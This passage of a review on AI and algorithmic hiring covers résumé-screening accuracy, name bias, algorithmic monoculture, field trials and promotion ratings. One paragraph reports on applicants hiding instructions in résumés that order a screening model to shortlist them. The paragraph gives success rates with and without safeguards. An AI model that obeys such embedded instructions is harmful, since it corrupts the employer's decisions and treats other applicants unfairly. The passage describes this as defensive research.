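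Unlike the penalties for models trained on personnel data, this method doesn't require performance ratings, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever applies it also has to know which characteristic to remove, and the researchers tested only black against white and male against female. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't make the edit, because only the developer has access to the activations.

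### Choosing the better candidate

A model can treat every name alike and still be poor at choosing staff. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the better-qualified candidate. They created résumés that met every requirement stated in real job adverts, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so that one résumé in each pair was better by design. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

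| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges reflect differences between résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. In most models, over 80% of errors were failures to choose a candidate, and an employer could pass those cases to a recruiter. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, more often chose the weaker candidate. When Castleman and colleagues used real, anonymised résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

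The researchers also gave the models equally qualified candidates whose names or affiliations signalled different demographic groups. For software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to choose in 99% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18%. When the models had to pick someone, they generally chose white men least often, although GPT-5's selection rates were almost equal across groups.

The researchers call the share of correct choices "criterion validity". It shows whether a model's choices reflect the qualifications in an advert. It is not validity in the sense of a correlation with job performance, which those qualifications may or may not predict.

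Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same approach in *Can AI Judge You?*, a November audit of whether models are ready for employers to use. They tested four newer models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and the results depended heavily on the kind of answer they asked for. MiniMax-M3, for example, gave one software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when they asked for a yes-or-no answer, the model shortlisted every version.

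Scores were generally more sensitive to qualifications than yes-or-no answers were, but the cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer that switched models and kept its old cut-off could therefore end up with a very different shortlist.

When comparing two résumés directly, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran instead found an advantage for the first candidate, so employers can't correct for position with a single rule. It is safer to run each comparison in both orders and send conflicting results to a person.

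The audit found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which have constitutional protection, but individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-oss-120b scored two versions of a weakened software résumé 55 and 78 when only the surname differed, although it had given both names 85 on the original résumé. In other examples, the gap was reversed. The researchers selected these cases afterwards, so they show that large differences can occur but not how often they do.

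Applicants can also try to manipulate the model by hiding instructions in a résumé, such as an order to shortlist them. In the audit's tests, these attacks succeeded up to about 96% of the time without safeguards. The researchers reduced this to below 6% by clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions and telling the model who was allowed to change the rules. Similar controls cut the success rate of unauthorised requests by staff from about 65% to 1%.

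### Résumé summaries

Some recruiters may ask a model only for a summary of a candidate, not a decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined almost a million such summaries. Four models wrote them from 1,073 artificial résumés under names associated with eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the candidate's fit for the job.

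The facts changed little with the name, but the assessment sometimes differed. In one example for a chief executive's job, Llama's output described the applicant as having "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another. A reader could take the first phrase to mean potential and the second to mean experience.

The researchers then had two of the same four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score candidates from one to ten. When GPT-4o-mini received the original résumé, its scores for the eight names differed by at least two points in 5.4% of cases. That share rose to 14.0% when it received only the assessment sentence. For Gemma, it rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. With the full summary, both models' results were close to those for the original résumé.

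When the two models scored original résumés, some racial groups did slightly better than others on average. When the models scored only the assessment sentence, no group consistently scored higher or lower, but individuals' scores varied more. An auditor who compared only group averages could conclude that the summaries had made the process fairer.

Much of this variation was not specific to names. Among cases where a new name changed the wording unusually, 72% to 88% also changed unusually when the researchers ran the same name twice. An employer could check for this without collecting data on race or sex, by generating each summary twice and sending inconsistent pairs to a recruiter. Models produced the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how human recruiters would react.

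### When many employers use similar models

An applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but that helps less if both use the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. An algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 5% and last 25%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 75% of the time.

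If each firm uses its own recruiter, the firm that chooses first gets the excellent applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter has a 62.5% chance of ranking that person above the remaining ordinary applicant. Overall, one of the firms gets the excellent applicant 81% of the time. Yet if each firm is equally likely to choose first, each does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

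This outcome is possible but not inevitable. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results can improve dramatically when firms respond strategically to the algorithm's output instead of simply following its recommendation. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concluded that shared advice does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. But a labour market that works well on average can still repeatedly shut some people out.

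Creel and Hellman focused on that concern in a 2022 paper on algorithmic arbitrariness. According to Nghiem and colleagues, they argued that systematic exclusion for arbitrary reasons is harmful even if it doesn't fall on one group more than another. A test for disparate impact would not detect exclusion that falls evenly across groups. If ten employers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting someone, the chance that all ten do so is about one in 10 million, but it is 20% if they all rely on the same decision.

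*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tests ten models from different developers for this pattern, before and after post-training. Each model chose between two fictional applicants for the same job. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age, and repeated each choice 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

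The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. It was 20.1% for applicants over 45, compared with 14.5% for those under 35. Post-training also lowered older applicants' chances relative to younger ones by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Most of the experiments on names would not have detected this because they did not vary age.

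The 17.3% does not estimate how many people would be shut out of work, because every contest has a loser. If all ten models agreed perfectly, about half of the applicants would count as excluded, even if every decision were correct. If the models' preferences were independent coin tosses, the figure would be about 1%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to closer agreement about qualifications, which an employer might welcome.

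The age gap is harder to defend because the younger and older versions had the same skills and work history. But an earlier graduation date with the same list of jobs might suggest slower progress or missing years, so it may convey more than age. Human discrimination, by contrast, varied greatly between companies in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, so applicants had a better chance of finding an employer that treated them fairly.

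### Real applicants, settings and jobs

Paired résumés isolate the effect of a name by removing the other differences between groups. A model that ignores names can still mark down résumés for proxies such as career gaps. These experiments are therefore better at finding disparate treatment than disparate impact, and they can't predict the impact ratio among an employer's own applicants. Names are also an imperfect cue to group membership, since they can suggest social class.

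Results also depend on how the employer sets up the system. It may remove names, write its own instructions, set a strict cut-off or buy a product that works differently from a chatbot. Yashwant and colleagues tested a system that converts résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranks candidates by how closely the two match. Even Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. An employer needs to test the exact system it uses and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

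These experiments could show that a name changed a score, or that a model overlooked a qualification, but because nobody was hired, they could not show whether the people the model preferred would have done the job better. To find that out, an employer has to hire some people using the model and others without it, then compare their work.

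## Trials and company records of algorithmic hiring

In June 1999 a US retail chain began replacing its paper application forms with computer kiosks. Each applicant took a 100-question personality test, and the store manager received a colour-coded score. Red marked the lowest quarter of scores, yellow the next quarter and green the top half. Managers still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire, but the company strongly discouraged them from choosing anyone with a red score, and fewer than 1% of recruits had one.

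The 1,363 stores adopted the kiosks at different times over a year. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) used these differences in timing to measure the effect, comparing the change at each store after its switch with the change over the same months at stores that had not yet switched. Their records covered 33,924 recruits, of whom 8,363 had taken the test. They measured performance by how long recruits stayed, because the company wanted to reduce turnover and half its recruits left within 99 days. With testing, the average stay rose by about 22 days, or 12%.

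Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. The stores hired about 9% of applicants. If they had hired everyone above the score that 9% of white applicants reached, the normal-curve formula from the validation studies implies that the impact ratio for black applicants would have been about 0.70. Yet the racial mix of recruits did not measurably change. Black and white recruits each stayed about 23 days longer than before and Hispanic recruits 13 days longer, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

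A test can have a score gap between groups without changing who gets hired. Its effect on hiring depends on whether it rates a group lower than managers already did. An impact ratio compares two groups under one hiring method, while this study compared two methods. Autor and Scarborough concluded that both the test and the managers' informal judgement were probably unbiased. Hiring would also have stayed the same if both had been equally biased, and the argument against that possibility relies on a simulation.

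### Managers who overrule the score

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied what happened when managers went against a similar score at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. A vendor's test again sorted applicants into green, yellow and red. Introducing the test made recruits stay about 25% longer.

The researchers then examined 445 managers who had hired 91,000 people with the test in place. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower colour while an applicant with a higher one went unhired:

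exception rate = pairs in which the lower-scoring applicant got the job ÷ the largest number of such pairs possible

Suppose a manager has five green and five yellow applicants for two jobs and hires one of each. The yellow recruit was hired ahead of the four remaining green applicants, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring two yellow applicants would have produced the maximum of ten, so the exception rate is 40%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

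Recruits stayed about 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate, even when the comparison was among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their recruits should have done better. A more direct comparison uses applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Green and yellow applicants in this group stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red applicants hired ahead of them.

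Managers who overruled the test might have been giving up length of service for better work. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of recruits, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. However, the records don't include job offers, so a manager whose green-rated applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored them. Managers also weren't randomly assigned to follow or overrule the test. The findings are about the quality of recruits, so they can't show whether the exceptions helped or harmed any racial group.

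### A résumé screener and a coin toss

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment in which a large company tested a résumé-screening model on applicants for software engineering jobs at one location. The company had trained the model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. The model used applicants' education, work history, listed skills and the other words on their résumés to predict who would receive a job offer. The programmers did not correct for the fact that recruiters had chosen which applicants to interview.

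Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company then randomly assigned half of the 800 to get an interview automatically and the other half to go through human screeners as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

In the group that went to the screeners, about 50% got an interview. In the automatic group the figure was about 80%, because the remaining 20% withdrew. The extra 30% were people whom the model had approved but the screeners would have rejected. Nobody could tell exactly which individuals these were, but Cowgill could calculate how often they succeeded:

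success rate = (offers in the automatic group − offers in the usual group) ÷ (interviews in the automatic group − interviews in the usual group)

Suppose each group had 100 people. If the automatic group had 80 interviews and 27 offers, and the usual group had 50 interviews and 16 offers, the 30 extra interviews would have produced 11 offers, a success rate of 37%. These counts are made up, but Cowgill did find a rate of 37%, which was 14% higher than the rate for applicants whom both the model and the screeners selected. Applicants whom only the model selected were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted each day. This measure is crude because good programmers may write less code, although colleagues reviewed each contribution.

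The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral or previous experience. Cowgill's draft reports the direction of these changes but not their size, so the experiment is stronger evidence about performance than about fairness.

Cowgill argues that a model trained on biased decisions could improve on them because the recruiters were inconsistent as well as biased. Suppose graduates of little-known colleges would pass 60% of interviews and graduates of famous colleges only 20%, but a recruiter choosing between one of each picks the graduate of the little-known college just 30% of the time. If the records count everyone without an interview as a failure, they will show offers for 18% of applicants from little-known colleges (30% × 60%) and 14% from famous ones (70% × 20%). A model trained on these records will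 correctly rank applicants from little-known colleges higher. If the recruiter picks them only 20% of the time, the figures become 12% and 16%, and the model will rank applicants from famous colleges higher, reproducing the recruiter's bias.

The recruiter's inconsistency in choosing whom to interview therefore acts as a series of small experiments. But Cowgill shows that if the interviewers are also prejudiced and mark a group down harshly enough, no amount of this inconsistency will remove the bias from the model.

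Looking only at a model's weights can also mislead an auditor. A model that subtracts points for inexperience may still increase the hiring of inexperienced people if recruiters had been penalising them even more. In this experiment, the weights often had the opposite sign to the model's effect on hiring.

The company used the model to add interviews but never to refuse them. Applicants whom the model scored below 10% went to the human screeners as before, and some of them got jobs. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a model to find people whom recruiters overlook, but much weaker evidence for using one to reject people automatically, which is how the employers who spoke to the ICO often saved time.

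### A bonus for uncertainty

Cowgill's model benefited from accidental experiments, but an employer can also experiment deliberately. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared the usual kind of screening model with one designed to learn about unfamiliar applicants. The study used 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired roughly a tenth of those it interviewed.

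The idea comes from *bandit problems* in mathematics, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never discover that another pays more. An employer that interviews only the kinds of people it has hired before has the same problem. It needs to balance *exploitation*, choosing people who look best on current evidence, with *exploration*, choosing people it can learn from.

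The researchers replayed the company's records as if each rule had been in charge of interviews:

1. They trained a model on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, to predict whether an interview would lead to a hire. Both rules started from this model.
2. They took applicants from 2018 onwards in rounds of 100. The highest-prediction rule ranked them by predicted chance of being hired. The exploration rule added a bonus to each prediction, which was larger when the applicant differed more from people already in the records.
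3. Each rule chose as many people as the company's recruiters had really interviewed.
4. The researchers added the outcomes of the chosen people to that rule's records where they were known, retrained the model and moved to the next round.

The exploration rule's score is:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B, where B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of facts about the applicant and x̄ is the average list. V is a table of how much those facts vary, and vary together, across all the records. The bonus is large when an applicant differs from the average in a way that is rare in the records. The multiplier of 1.96 is the standard one for a 95% confidence interval, so the rule in effect ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

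For a single yes-or-no fact, the formula simplifies to B = |x − x̄| ÷ √[n × x̄ × (1 − x̄)], where n is the number of records. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in the records studied theatre, so x̄ is 0.05. A theatre graduate's bonus is 0.27, and everyone else's is about 0.01. A theatre graduate with a predicted 15% chance of being hired therefore scores 0.42, and another applicant with a predicted 30% chance scores 0.31. The highest-prediction rule would have picked the other applicant.

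The bonus for unfamiliar applicants shrinks as the employer interviews more people like them. If the employer interviews 150 more theatre graduates, their bonus falls to about 0.13, so one with the same 15% prediction now scores 0.28 and no longer gets the interview. Theatre graduates will keep getting interviews only if enough of the 150 did well to raise the prediction.

In the company's data, the two rules had opposite effects on race:

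| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% (actual) |
| Highest prediction | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploration without data on race, ethnicity or sex | 14% | Slightly lower than with the data |
| Highest prediction with racial quotas | 19% | About 10% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the highest-prediction rule cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploration rule more than doubled it. Women made up 41% of the applicants chosen by the highest-prediction rule, 38% of those chosen by the exploration rule and 34% of those chosen by the recruiters. The exploration rule had no diversity target, and the bonuses it gave Black and Hispanic applicants were only slightly larger on average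 than those it gave others.

The quota performed badly because the researchers applied it to every round of 100 applicants. The model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant each time, whether the round contained several strong ones or none. The exploration rule could select more of these applicants when they were promising and fewer when they weren't.

The exploration rule is not obviously fair when measured by impact ratio. The figures imply that recruiters selected Black and Hispanic applicants at about 0.7 times the rate of other applicants, and that the highest-prediction rule would have selected them at 0.3 times the rate of others. The exploration rule would have selected other applicants at about half the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants. It also used race directly, so a US employer that adopted it would risk a disparate treatment claim. Removing race, ethnicity and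 sex from the data left Black and Hispanic applicants with 14% of interviews, close to their share of applications.

Removing those fields also raised Asian applicants' share of interviews from 43% to 63% and lowered white applicants' share from 33% to 23%. Most people in the records were Asian, so being Asian had counted as a common trait and reduced an applicant's bonus. Without those fields, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories raised their bonus more.

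### Outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The race figures are simple counts because the company knew the race of most applicants, but the hiring rates are estimates because most of the people the rules chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues approached this selective-labels problem in three ways.

They began with applicants who had been interviewed. They built a model of the recruiters' preferences, then used it and the highest-prediction rule separately to select the top half of the interviewees. The company had hired 17% of the people selected only by the highest-prediction rule, compared with 7% of those selected only by the recruiter model. The exploration rule did about as well as the highest-prediction rule. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected before the interview, and the recruiters' main contribution might have been to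 remove the weakest applicants.

The estimates of 32% and 27% come from a method called *inverse propensity weighting*, which uses interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants who were not interviewed. Suppose a rule chooses 10 applicants with business degrees and 10 with theatre degrees, and recruiters had interviewed five of the business graduates and one of the theatre graduates. Each business interviewee counts as two people and the theatre interviewee counts as 10. If the company hired one of the five business interviewees and also the theatre interviewee, the estimated hiring rate is (2 + 10) ÷ 20, or 60%. If it had rejected the theatre interviewee, the estimate would have been 10%.

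The method works only if recruiters had no important information that is missing from the data. This is fairly plausible, because recruiters never met applicants at this stage and saw mostly standardised online forms. But they could see which university an applicant attended, while the data recorded only broader facts, such as whether it was highly ranked.

To check for hidden information, the researchers relied on the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of generosity approved 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden talent, the strict ones should have ended up with better interviewees. Their interviewees were no better, which supports the assumption behind the weighting.

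Because applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, a third comparison could focus on those who got an interview only because their recruiter was generous. Among these borderline cases, the company hired about 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. This 2.2-point difference is much smaller than the increase from 10% to 27%. Its standard error is about 2.9 points if the two estimates are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. So could the highest-prediction rule's advantage, 8.5% against 5.6%. The algorithms did better under all three methods, but the results are least certain under this one, which requires the weakest assumptions.

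The racial difference is clearer for the highest-prediction rule. Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of borderline applicants with high scores under that rule and 13.9% of those with low scores. Following the rule would therefore have reduced their share even if recruiters had applied it only to close calls.

A higher hiring rate saves the company interviews, but it doesn't prove that the new recruits will be better at the job. The models are trained to predict the company's own hiring decisions, so a model could succeed by learning the interviewers' prejudices. Performance ratings were available for only 180 of the people hired, too few to settle whether the algorithms choose better workers. In this group, the people the recruiters' model preferred were less likely to get a top rating. The algorithms' scores had weak positive links with ratings or promotion, which were not always statistically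 significant.

The exploration rule also could learn only from interviews that human recruiters had arranged. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five outcomes. Over the 16 months, the share of Black and Hispanic people it selected did not fall, so there was no sign that they were doing worse than predicted. A live trial would let an employer see the outcomes of everyone the rule selected.

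### Who applies and who is chosen

A hiring tool can change the mix of recruits before it scores anyone by affecting who completes an application. Suppose 1,000 men and 400 women start applying for a job, and 60% of the men but only 40% of the women finish. If the employer hires 10% of the finishers in each group, it takes on 60 men and 16 women, so women make up 21% of recruits. If a change in the process raises women's completion rate to 60%, the employer hires 24 women, and their share rises to 29%. The impact ratio is 1.0 in both cases because it compares hiring rates only among people who finished.

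Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested how AI assessment affects applicants and evaluators in field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. The gap between men's and women's completion rates narrowed when applicants knew that AI would assess them. Survey answers suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. Evaluators rated women lower than men when they had no AI scores, but this gap disappeared when they could see each applicant's score.

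The researchers calculated that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before it produced less gender diversity than the process without it. That conclusion depends partly on applicants' trust. If women stopped believing the AI was fairer, the increase in completed applications could disappear even if the scores stayed the same.

In a trial that Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported in 2025, a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Compared with applicants assigned to a human interviewer, those assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. The gain in retention came from more people starting, since those who started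 were about as likely to stay as recruits interviewed by humans. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

Ada Aka, Emil Palikot, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani ran an experiment, also published in 2025, with about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job. One group went through ordinary résumé screening and the other had a structured video interview with an AI. People who advanced from either group then had the same kind of final interview with a person who did not know how they had been selected. About 53% of those from the AI group passed, compared with 29% from the résumé group. Part of the improvement might have come from interviewing people earlier, whether by AI or by a person, because any interview reveals more than a résumé.

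In both experiments, people made the final assessment of the candidates, so the results don't show how well the AI itself judged them. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), a natural field experiment from Monash University, tested this by following applicants into the labour market. It used asynchronous interviews, in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer present. The AI's assessments predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters' assessments. This measure of success doesn't depend on one company's opinion of its own recruits. But other employers may share the same prejudices, so a biased assessment could still predict success well.

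### Whether a reviewer corrects the tool

Many employers have a person review the tool's recommendations to catch mistakes, and data-protection law sometimes requires this. It works only if reviewers can recognise a bad recommendation and are willing to reject it.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested whether racially biased AI recommendations influence people screening résumés. The 528 participants screened candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Simulated AI systems made the recommendations, and the researchers controlled how strongly each system favoured a particular race. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the advice favoured no group. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations sometimes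 influenced even participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) makes the result sound broader than it is. The 90% is the highest figure in the experiment, not the average, and the study does not describe its participants as professional recruiters. The participants also had no stake in who got the job. Experienced recruiters might resist bad advice more often, or they might follow it more readily after months of seeing mostly good recommendations.

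Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes. This effect would be too small to rely on when the AI is strongly biased.

Cowgill's experiment shows that professionals can be swayed too. Screeners who didn't know the model's recommendation agreed with it on 60% of the applicants who had not withdrawn. In the automatic group, where screeners knew the model had recommended an interview, the agreement rate was 85%. The coin toss had made the two groups of applicants comparable, so knowing the recommendation probably caused the difference. However, applicants in the automatic group were getting an interview anyway, so some screeners may have agreed because disagreeing would have changed nothing.

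In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers had real authority to overrule the hiring test and often did. The results were worse on average, so a reviewer's independence does not guarantee better decisions. In Cowgill's data, screeners' ratings alone predicted who would pass an interview, but they did not improve the prediction once he accounted for the model's score.

Deferring to a tool can be useful if the tool is less biased than the reviewer. This seems to have been true in the experiments by Avery and colleagues, where evaluators became fairer to women because they took account of the scores. In Wilson's experiment, participants were even-handed until they saw the AI's advice. People moved towards the tool in both cases, so the effect on fairness depended on whether the tool or the reviewer was more biased to begin with.

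An employer can measure how much its reviewers add to a hiring tool's score. It can ask them to record a decision on a random sample of applicants before they see the score, then compare those decisions with the ones they make when the score is visible. If the only difference is that the second set agrees more with the tool, the reviewers are adding little. To tell whether the reviewers or the tool were right when they disagreed, the employer also needs to learn how some of the rejected applicants would have performed, perhaps by interviewing a few at random.

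### Which employers take part

These studies cover a small and unusual set of employers. Apart from the 15 firms in Hoffman's data, most of the evidence on job performance comes from single-company studies. Hoffman and colleagues note that firms tend to buy a technology when they expect it to help them, so the 25% gain may not apply to firms that chose not to buy the test. Vendors supplied the data for both studies of job tests, and Scarborough worked for the company that owned the retail chain's testing provider. The agreement for that study let the researchers publish any factually accurate conclusion. Still, an employer that suspects its own tool of discriminating has little reason to invite economists to examine it.

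An employer may also benefit less from a hiring model when its rivals adopt one too. The candidates chosen only by Cowgill's model were 12% less likely to show evidence of a competing job offer, which probably helped the company recruit them. Rivals with similar models would have competed for the same people.

Follow-up is short as well. Thirty days is long enough to see whether someone turns up and stays through training, but not whether they become good at the job. In the retail chain and the service firms, half of recruits left within about 100 days, so a few months of follow-up covered most of a typical recruit's time in the job. For software engineers and consultants, the important differences may take years to appear.

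The résumé studies also predate chatbots that could write an applicant's résumé. The applications in *Hiring as Exploration* end in April 2019, and Cowgill's draft dates from March 2020. Cowgill's model used details such as whether an applicant had written "served" or "directed". Those words may reveal less about a person if the same software wrote thousands of applicants' résumés.

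## Personnel records on promotion, ratings and resignations

An employer has years of records on each internal candidate for promotion, so it should be able to predict more about them than about an outside applicant. But the outcomes a model is trained to predict are mostly managers' opinions, and managers also influence many of the other fields in the records, such as who led a project or took a course. Employees with low scores usually stay at the company, where a manager who has seen the score can help make the prediction come true.

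There is much less evidence on promotion than on hiring. A company may choose at random who gets an interview, as in Cowgill's experiment, but few would fill a senior job that way. Most of the evidence comes from human ratings at single companies and concerns sex, not race or disability. It is better evidence of what a promotion model would learn than of what happens when a company uses one.

### Performance and potential at a retail chain

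Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Once a year, managers rated each person from 1 to 3 on performance, meaning past achievements such as meeting sales targets, and on potential, meaning expected future contributions. Employees never saw their ratings. The two ratings together form a *Nine Box* grid, a format common in large companies and HR software. When a job became vacant, the hiring manager often asked HR for candidates with strong ratings.

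Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. In an average year, 11.0% of women and 12.6% of men were promoted. *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) gives the rates for each combination of ratings in a table that leaves out people with the lowest performance rating.

| Performance and potential | Share of men | Share of women | Men promoted per year | Women promoted per year |
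|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |
| High, medium | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| High, low | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Medium, high | 3% | 2% | 21% | 25% |
| Medium, medium | 23% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Medium, low | 43% | 47% | 9% | 8% |

Employees rated excellent on performance but low on potential were promoted slightly less often than average performers with the same potential rating. Women were more likely than men to be in this group.

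Differences in potential ratings accounted for 53% of the overall promotion gap. The share was 48% among people with equal performance ratings, and 33% when the researchers also controlled for age, length of service, race and workplace.

Benson and colleagues tested whether women's later performance justified their lower potential ratings by comparing men and women with the same two ratings. A year later, the women scored about 0.03 points higher on the three-point performance scale. That is a small difference, but employees with medium potential ratings scored only 0.09 points higher than those with low ones. Managers still gave the women lower potential ratings the following year.

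Sales records suggest that managers did not inflate women's performance ratings. Among 1,062 workers who had both sales records and ratings at some point, women sold more relative to their targets than men and had higher performance ratings, but their potential ratings were 0.12 points lower. Women were also no more likely to quit. They took about 0.05 months more leave a year than men, but managers would have had to expect about four extra months to justify the gap in potential ratings.

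The time horizon is harder to settle. If managers took "potential" to mean the chance of running the company in 20 years, an employee's performance next year can't show that the ratings were wrong. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that such a definition would be of little use for choosing a department manager.

They also tested whether women had to meet a higher standard for promotion. If so, women who were barely promoted should outperform men who were barely promoted. To identify these borderline cases, the researchers used differences in how often the company promoted people with the same job title at other locations. In the 2025 appendix, borderline women did about 0.05 points better than borderline men (standard error about 0.03), but this difference could be due to chance, and the comparison of all employees is much stronger evidence.

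### What a promotion model would learn

A model trained to predict these potential ratings would learn to underrate women, which is the label bias described earlier. A model trained to predict promotions from the two ratings would also reproduce part of the gap in promotion rates, even if its data didn't include sex. Women's lower potential ratings contributed 0.90 points of the 1.64-point gap, while their higher performance ratings offset 0.16 points. The model would therefore predict a gap of about 0.74 points, or 45% of the real one.

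Dropping the potential ratings removes real information as well as bias. When Benson and colleagues simulated promotions without using sex or potential, the gap fell from 1.7 points to 0.6, but the expected performance of the people promoted also fell. In another simulation, they raised the potential rating of each top-performing woman by one level, unless it was already high. This eliminated the gap and improved expected performance. They don't propose this adjustment as a policy, since managers could lower women's ratings in advance to cancel it out. It would also treat employees differently because of their sex.

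*Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues, 2026) describes gender differences among 20,199 employees of a European-based wholesaler as small to negligible, but its numbers are closer to the retailer's than that description suggests.

| | Retailer | Wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratings | Women slightly higher | Women slightly lower |
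| Men's lead in potential, on a three-point scale | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Promotion rates, men and women | 12.6% and 11.0% | 4.4% and 3.8% |
| Impact ratio for promotion | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Both companies would pass the four-fifths rule. The wholesaler's gender gap in ratings of potential was no longer statistically significant after accounting for differences between its 43 subsidiaries, so it may partly reflect where women work. The researchers had only one round of appraisals and could not test whether men deserved their higher ratings. The ratings predicted promotion about equally well for both sexes, but they would also do so if biased ratings fed directly into promotions.

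Ratings of potential correlated more strongly with age (−0.31) than with being a woman (−0.11). A model trained on these ratings could therefore learn to mark down older employees even more than women. Some of the age difference may be genuine, because the wholesaler's definition of potential included "ambition to grow".

### Reviews, assignments, networks and leave

Written reviews may contain bias that a numerical rating doesn't show. Textio, an HR software company, analysed 23,000 reviews and surveyed 450 workers. It found that managers were inconsistent about who received useful feedback, and that the wording seemed to depend partly on race or gender, according to HR Brew's *Race and gender stereotypes permeate in performance reviews, study finds* (2024). Textio has a commercial interest in this claim. Differences in wording could also reflect differences in the work, so the text alone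 can't show how much of the difference is due to bias.

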